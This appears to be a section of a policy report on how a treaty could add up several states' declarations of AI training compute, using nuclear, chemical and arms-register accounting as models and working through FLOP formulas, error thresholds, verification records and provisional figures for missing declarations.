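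Errors that always point the same way are worse than random ones because they add up. By 2003, the plutonium measured at Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant was 206 kg less than expected, about 3 percent of the 6.9 tonnes that should have arrived since 1977. Reactor operators can't weigh the plutonium inside spent fuel, so they had calculated it from the reactors' operation. The plant measured it after dissolving the fuel. A review reduced the gap to 59 kg, largely by allowing for plutonium in waste and for radioactive decay. But the review came after 25 years of deliveries, when the early ones had become much harder to check.

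The state is responsible for explaining a gap in its accounts, even if a private company runs the plant. The standard agreement sets no single deadline for an explanation, but the IAEA can demand clarification of any report and send inspectors to measure the stock again. If the IAEA can't verify that nobody has diverted material, its Board of Governors can take the matter to the UN Security Council. The threat of referral gives states a reason to answer the IAEA that they don't have when they receive the chemical letters.

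The agreement also prevents a gap in responsibility during transport. The exporting state remains responsible for the material until the importing state takes over, at a point the two states choose but no later than the material's arrival. A compute treaty could apply the same principle to a job that moves from B to A halfway through a run.

### Arms reports that nobody has to reconcile

The UN General Assembly created the Register of Conventional Arms in 1991. It invites states to report by May 31 each year on their previous year's exports and imports in seven categories of major weapons, such as tanks, warships and combat aircraft. These reports are voluntary, but the Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, requires its parties to submit similar annual reports that also cover small arms.

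Exporters' and importers' figures often differ, partly because the treaty lets each state report either the transfers it authorized or those that took place. If an exporter licenses the sale of 20 armored vehicles and delivers 12 by December, it may report 20 while the importer reports 12, and both have followed the treaty. A state may leave out commercially sensitive or national security information, so a missing entry can also be legal.

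The UN Register's definition of a transfer also causes difficulty. Its experts decided that a transfer involves a change of ownership and control as well as physical movement. These can happen months apart, for example when a navy takes ownership of a ship in a foreign port and sails it home the following year.

Nobody has to explain a mismatch under either system. The treaty's secretariat distributes the reports but has no power to verify them, and there is no deadline for resolving a difference. Researchers and other governments can ask questions, but a state can ignore them.

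The reports are still useful when only one side submits them. If an importer does not report, the exporter's report may be the only official evidence of what the importer bought. Under a compute treaty, A's figure would often be the only one for the work done in N, and it should not be discarded just because N has not confirmed it.

### What is different about a training run

The three systems differ most in what happens after someone finds a mismatch. The IAEA can demand an answer and measure the material, the OPCW can write letters, and the arms secretariat can do none of these. The legal duty to answer isn't the only reason nuclear declarations match better, because nuclear material is also rarer and more closely guarded than industrial chemicals. But the chemical figures show that comparing declarations each year isn't enough to make them agree, since new mismatches add to the old ones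 if states can leave those unresolved.

A compute treaty would face the same problem of definitions. In the Covenant-72B run, for example, the compute total depends on whether rejected updates count. A shared run number would show that two figures refer to the same run, but the figures could still differ.

The sender and the receiver both report a shipment, but a training run can have many more reporting parties. In the example, the developer, the operators of three data centers and the governments of A, B and C could all submit figures. Some figures would cover the whole run, some a single site and some only the chips. More reports give more chances to catch a mistake, but they cannot be compared as simply as exports with imports.

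The other difference is that a training run leaves no physical objects for inspectors to count later. China and Japan both declare the chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War, and they work together to dig them up. At the end of 2024, China had declared 153,677 items and Japan 153,665, a difference of 12. International inspectors can visit the sites and recount whatever has not been destroyed, which can settle a dispute years later.

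After B's share of the run, inspectors cannot use the chips or the finished model as a closing stock. Only records made during the run can resolve a disagreement, and an operator may delete them within months. Under a yearly schedule like the chemical convention's, B would have until the end of March 2028 to declare a job that finished in January 2027, fourteen months earlier, and the letter about a mismatch would come after that declaration.

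## Combining several states' declarations into one run total

Inspectors can't recount a training run's FLOP after it ends, so the parties to a compute treaty would have to add up the total during the run. None of the published drafts appears to explain how. The draft by Scher and colleagues limits the total and requires reports, but it has no rule for combining two states' figures, which may use different definitions or leave out a site.

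The procedure below is therefore this report's own, with parts taken from European guidance on estimating training compute, a November 2026 plan for auditing AI companies, and nuclear material accounting.

### Six steps

1. Before training starts, the developer registers the run with its home state and receives an identifier. The registration gives the planned total, the model's size, the number of training tokens, the dates and every site.
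2. Each week, the developer's state declares how many tokens the whole run has processed. Each host state declares the computing done on its territory under that identifier.
3. The treaty's technical body converts the host figures into FLOP under a single definition.
4. It adds them up.
5. It compares the sum with a separate estimate for the whole run, based on the model's parameters and tokens.
6. If ordinary errors would not explain the gap, it asks the developer and the hosts for their records, and the states correct or explain their figures.

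State A has two roles in the example run, so it makes two declarations, one for the whole run and one for the chips on its own territory. If it sent only one, the technical body could not tell whether that declaration already included B's figure.

Registration has to come early enough for the host states to react. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's research center, recommends that developers notify the EU once they have committed chips to a run. They do this at most two weeks before training begins, when their estimates are reliable. Several governments would need longer to check a plan, so the developer could register a provisional version when it has designed the model, typically one to three months before training, and confirm the figures later.

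### Converting chip time into FLOP

B's operator may not know the model's size, but it knows how many chips worked and for how long. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for companies that train general-purpose models, gives a formula for this case:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time in seconds

Utilization is the fraction of the peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. For 292 H100s working in B for 30 days at 40 percent, the calculation is:

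292 × (9.9×10^14) × 0.40 × (2.592×10^6) ≈ 3.0×10^23 FLOP

If the number of chips changes during the run, the Commission applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results. The same method would also work for networks whose members join or leave partway through.

Utilization is the hardest of the four numbers to determine. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20 to 60 percent, so the highest plausible figure for a site can be three times the lowest. Hosts should therefore declare a measured utilization. If B's operator has to get it from the developer, B's figure is no longer an independent check on the developer's.

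A site with several types of chip needs another conversion. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log the hours each type of chip runs, convert them to a common unit such as H100-equivalents, and publish the conversion ratios. Suppose B's site had used Nvidia's B200, which is rated at about 2.27 H100s. An entry of 92,600 B200-hours would become about 210,000 H100-hours, which at 40 percent utilization is again 3×10^23 FLOP.

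The right ratio depends on what it is meant to compare. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that the rated speeds of very different chip designs measure different units of work. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Li found that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold while capacity in 8-bit operations had grown only 2.6-fold. Companies that each chose their own ratios could honestly disagree. For a limit in FLOP, the technical body should publish one table of peak speeds for every host to use.

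### Why honest figures differ

Even with the same formula and the same chips, B could declare quite different amounts for its share of the example run.

| What B does | B's figure (10^23 FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Follows the calculation above | 3.0 |
| Uses peak speed and ignores utilization | 7.5 |
| Combines utilization measured against the 8-bit peak with the 16-bit peak | 1.5 |
| Counts operations that the chips repeated to save memory | up to 4.0 |
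| Counts a day of work repeated after a failure | 3.1 |
| Counts a 33-day rental instead of 30 days of training | 3.3 |

The third row is about number formats. Chips can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and the shorter formats are less exact but faster. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so each state has to declare the format along with the speed.

The draft treaty counts either the operations in the format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, but it doesn't define the equivalent. If the conversion follows the number of bits, as the draft's measure of chip capacity does, 10^24 operations in 8-bit count as 10^24, and the same number in 32-bit count as 2×10^24. The European Commission counts every operation once, whatever its format. Under that conversion, the two rules give the same count for 8-bit and 16-bit training and differ only for longer formats.

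Whether repeated operations count also depends on the definition. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. If they do this throughout, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter and token, instead of the six assumed by the rule of thumb. The Commission excludes the repeated operations, but the draft refers to "the number of mathematical operations done", which would literally include them.

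The rules also differ on preparatory work. The Commission excludes experiments that yielded only knowledge, and Erben and colleagues would exclude abandoned versions of the model. But the draft's definition of a training run covers large searches for the best training settings if they update parameters. For synthetic training data, the Commission leaves out public data but counts samples the developer threw away, while Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out the generation of reusable data.

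A host can't sort chip time into these categories, because it sees only that the cluster is busy. The simplest solution is for B to declare everything the chips did under the identifier, and for the developer to list deductions with a reason for each. The technical body could then accept or reject a deduction without asking B to recalculate.

Hardware failures may have little effect on the total. During the training of Meta's Llama 3, a chip failed about every three hours, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this reduced utilization by only 1 percent. Differences in the dates covered can cause a larger error. A customer may rent chips for several days before training begins, so every declaration should cover the same days in the same time zone.

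### Testing the gap

Suppose state A declares 6×10^23 FLOP and state B declares 3×10^23, for a total of 9×10^23. The developer reports a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 2.62 trillion tokens, for which the rule of thumb gives 1.1×10^24 FLOP. The declared total is 2×10^23 FLOP below this estimate.

The importance of the gap depends on how accurate the three figures are. Suppose each has a standard error of 5 percent and the errors are independent. In units of 10^23 FLOP, the standard errors are 0.30 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.55 for the whole-run estimate. They combine in the same way as weighing errors in nuclear accounting:

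σ = √(0.30² + 0.15² + 0.55²) ≈ 0.64

The gap of 2 is about 3.1 standard errors, so it needs an explanation under the nuclear inspectors' rule, which sets the threshold at three. If the figures were less accurate, the same gap would not need an explanation.

| Standard error of each figure | Combined error (10^23 FLOP) | Gap in combined errors | Chance of so large a gap from error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
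| 5% | 0.64 | 3.1 | about 2 in 1,000 |
| 6% | 0.77 | 2.6 | about 1 in 100 |
| 15% | 1.9 | 1.0 | about 30% |
| 30% | 3.9 | 0.5 | about 60% |

If the error is 30 percent, the gap isn't enough to show that a site is missing. The European guidelines allow that much error, since they let a company use any method it believes to be accurate within 30 percent. This margin covers the overall error and isn't a standard error. If it covered 95 percent of cases, the standard error would be about 15 percent, and error could still explain the gap. Such a margin is workable for the EU because its threshold triggers duties for a model, but it is too wide for a treaty that depends on detecting a missing site.

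Some evidence suggests that errors near 5 percent are achievable. Erben and colleagues estimated the compute used to train Llama 3.1 at 3.8×10^25 FLOP with the rule of thumb and 4.06×10^25 FLOP with a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6 percent. But when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, estimates from hardware and from parameters can differ by a factor of two.

Dean and Larsen argue that extra auditing measures could hold the error in companies' compute accounts to about 6 percent, even if a company had strong reasons to mislead. Nobody has tested this. The companies' accounts would also show how a company divides its compute between activities, not the size of one run. If 6 percent were the standard error of every figure here, the gap would fall just below the threshold in the three-error rule.

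Errors that the hosts share weaken the test further. If A and B rely on the same assumed utilization, their figures will be too high or too low together. Their combined error is then 0.45 instead of 0.34, and the gap shrinks to 2.8 times that error. Having each host measure its own utilization is therefore worthwhile.

Averaging the two totals would be a mistake, because one of them may omit a site. Erben and colleagues recommend taking the harmonic mean of the hardware and parameter estimates, but their method is meant for a single company whose two estimates both cover the whole run. In the example, the harmonic mean of 9×10^23 and 1.1×10^24 is 9.9×10^23, which would put the run one percent under the limit.

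A significant gap doesn't by itself prove that the run broke the ban. The developer's estimate of 1.1×10^24 FLOP has a standard error of 5 percent, so it is only 1.8 standard errors above the limit. Suppose an inquiry then finds records of 2×10^23 FLOP in N, also accurate to 5 percent. The three site figures now add up to 1.1×10^24 FLOP with a standard error of 3.5×10^22, so their total is 2.9 standard errors above the limit. Combining this total with the developer's estimate, and giving more weight to the more accurate of the two, raises the excess to 3.4 standard errors.

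The treaty could avoid some arguments over runs that end close to the limit by restricting the compute a developer plans to use as well as the compute it actually uses. A developer whose estimates might be wrong by 30 percent would have to plan for no more than 7.7×10^23 FLOP to be sure of staying under 10^24. With an error of at most 10 percent, it could plan for 9.1×10^23, so better measurement would allow a larger run.

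Weekly declarations make the test useful for preventing a breach. If the percentage errors are the same from the start, the gap is already 3.1 combined errors after seven days. By then the run has used only about 2.6×10^23 FLOP, so A can still stop it long before it reaches the limit.

### Finding the cause

An inquiry should begin with the explanations that are easiest to check, such as dates, number formats and deductions. Officials would then check utilization, which alone could explain the whole gap. If A and B had both assumed 40 percent utilization but their chips had achieved 49 percent, the two sites would have performed 1.1×10^24 FLOP between them. The run would then be illegal even without an undeclared site.

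Token records can distinguish between these two explanations. For a 70-billion-parameter model, A's declared share corresponds to about 1.43 trillion tokens and B's to 0.71 trillion, which leaves 0.48 trillion of the 2.62 trillion unexplained. If the logs from A and B show that their sites processed these tokens as well, the hosts underestimated their chips' speed. Otherwise, the developer has to show where the rest of the training took place.

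The treaty should give the developer and the hosts a few days to reply and require them to keep all records of the run from the moment they receive the question. It should also let A pause a run whose developer doesn't answer. Some honest developers will face a false alarm, so the first reply should take them no more than an afternoon.

### Records behind the figures

Four kinds of record could support a declaration, and they are at very different stages of development.

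| Record | What it supports | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | the most a site could have computed | needs only counting and serial numbers, but no international register exists |
| Facility logs and power readings | chip-hours and utilization | operators already collect much of the data |
| Checkpoints | the model's size and its progress over time | developers save them routinely, but no treaty procedure exists for checking them |
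| Rerunning samples | that the declared work produced the model | proposed; needs a data center that all sides trust |

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of chip locations, and five include reports on how operators use their chips. Outside estimates are a poor substitute for a register. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them, but identified the facilities for only 15 percent. Its *AI chip sales* data are most certain for Nvidia's chips and least certain for Amazon's Trainium chips.

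Facility logs are closer to being ready for use, because cloud companies already record their customers' workloads for billing and performance monitoring. For very large clusters, Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept summaries of the average number of chips, their utilization and the running time, since logs for each chip would be unwieldy.

Electricity readings are a separate check on the chip count. Epoch AI estimates a cluster's peak power by multiplying the chips' rated power by 1.82 to account for other computer equipment, and by another factor for cooling and other building loads. For 292 H100s at 700 watts each and a building factor of 1.3, the result is 0.48 megawatts, or about 350 megawatt-hours over 30 days. A much higher reading would suggest that B had left out some chips, unless the building had other customers. A matching reading would support the chip-hours but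 wouldn't show what the chips were computing.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training so that the developer can resume after a failure. Anyone with access to one can count the parameters, which confirms one of the two numbers used in the whole-run estimate. The other, the number of tokens, is harder to confirm because it is recorded in the training logs and not in the model. An expert could guess the compute from the finished model's performance, but far too roughly to reveal a gap of 18 percent.

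Rerunning parts of the training gives the best evidence on tokens. A verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the declared training steps on the declared data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two need only match closely, because machines normally differ slightly in rounding. Suppose the developer divides the run into 1,000 segments and the verifier picks 30 at random. If a tenth of the segments were wrongly declared, the sample would include at least one about 96 percent of the time. Rerunning the 30 segments would take 100 H100s about ten days at 40 percent utilization.

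If a run merges copies of the model, this check could also point to a missing site. The verifier would try to reproduce a merged checkpoint from the work declared in A and B, and the result wouldn't match if N had contributed to the merge. The treaty would need to exempt such checks from its definition of a training run, because rerunning a segment also adjusts parameters.

Only three of the eight proposals include rerunning. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls the required trusted data center "a tall order" and estimates that most verification methods need years of research. It suggests that physical inspections could often substitute for immature technology. In 2025, *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, judged that states could not yet verify rules about data center computations, but could after about five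 years of serious effort. A treaty that began sooner would have to rely mainly on registers, logs and inspectors.

### Who adds up the figures and who sees them

State A is best placed to collect the developer's figures, but the Coalition Technical Body in the draft treaty would be a better choice to calculate the final total, because A may be in breach if that total is too high. The Technical Body should send its calculation to A and B so that each can check it.

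The body would still depend on A to make the company cooperate. The European Commission can demand information from developers under the AI Act and fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A treaty body would have no such powers over a private company unless the parties granted them, so A would need equivalent powers in its own law.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report on their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports, ideally with government support. An independent auditor whom all the parties accept could do part of the work of combining declarations by reading the parameter and token counts at the developer's offices and sending the technical body only the resulting FLOP total and its margin of error.

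This would protect what companies most want to keep secret. Erben and colleagues point out that estimates from parameters require details of the model's design and the size of its dataset, while hardware figures are usually less sensitive. The European Commission already has a legal duty to protect trade secrets and public security when it handles such information, and the treaty could place the same duty on the technical body's staff.

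Some states may not want even their own FLOP figures to be known, and a simple cryptographic method can hide them. A and B agree on a secret random number, say 25 in units of 10^23 FLOP. A adds it to its figure and reports 6 + 25 = 31, while B subtracts it and reports 3 − 25 = −22. The sum is still 9, but neither report reveals a state's share. However, the technical body could no longer compare B's figure with B's chip register, which is the first thing it would want to do after finding a gap. The method is therefore better suited to publishing a total for other governments than to investigating that total.

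Military sites are harder because, as Harack and colleagues note, the openness needed to prove compliance may make a state less secure. They propose a data center that all sides have verified, where software could check confidential records and release only the result. Until one exists, a state might let a few cleared inspectors see a military site's records and give everyone else only its FLOP count and run identifiers.

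### When a declaration is missing

Under Article II of the draft treaty, the parties already presume that AI development is aimed at creating superintelligence if it breaks the limits in Article IV without authorization from the Coalition Technical Body. This presumption supplies a motive, but a treaty that adds up declarations also needs provisional figures for any that are missing.

| What is missing | Provisional treatment | Who can correct it |
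|---|---|---|
| B's figure as host | registered chips at 60 percent utilization for the whole period | B or its operator |
| The figure for N | chips in the developer's contracts at full rated speed | the developer |
| The developer's total | host figures as a minimum; hosts pause the run | A or the developer |
| The run identifier | an unregistered run, which the host pauses | the customer |

The two utilization rates differ because different parties hold the records. If B's register lists 300 H100s and B sends no declaration, assuming full speed for 30 days would give 7.7×10^23 FLOP. With A's share, the total would be almost 1.4×10^24, and the developer would seem to be far over the limit because B failed to declare. Assuming 60 percent, the top of the normal range, gives 4.6×10^23 and a total just under 1.1×10^24, which is still high enough to make the developer press B's operator for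 its logs. For N, where the developer holds the records, it is still fair to presume full speed.

A party such as B would also breach its own duty to report by failing to declare, whatever the true figure was. Under a quota, the provisional figure would count against the state that failed to declare until it sent a better one.

Provisional figures should justify pausing a run and demanding records, but not a finding that a state broke the ban. This limit would be especially important in the draft treaty. If a presumed total above 10^24 FLOP were enough to trigger the presumption about superintelligence, a late form from B could be used to argue for the Protective Actions in Article XII, which can include military strikes. The parties should have to establish the total from actual records before they presume anything about the run's purpose.
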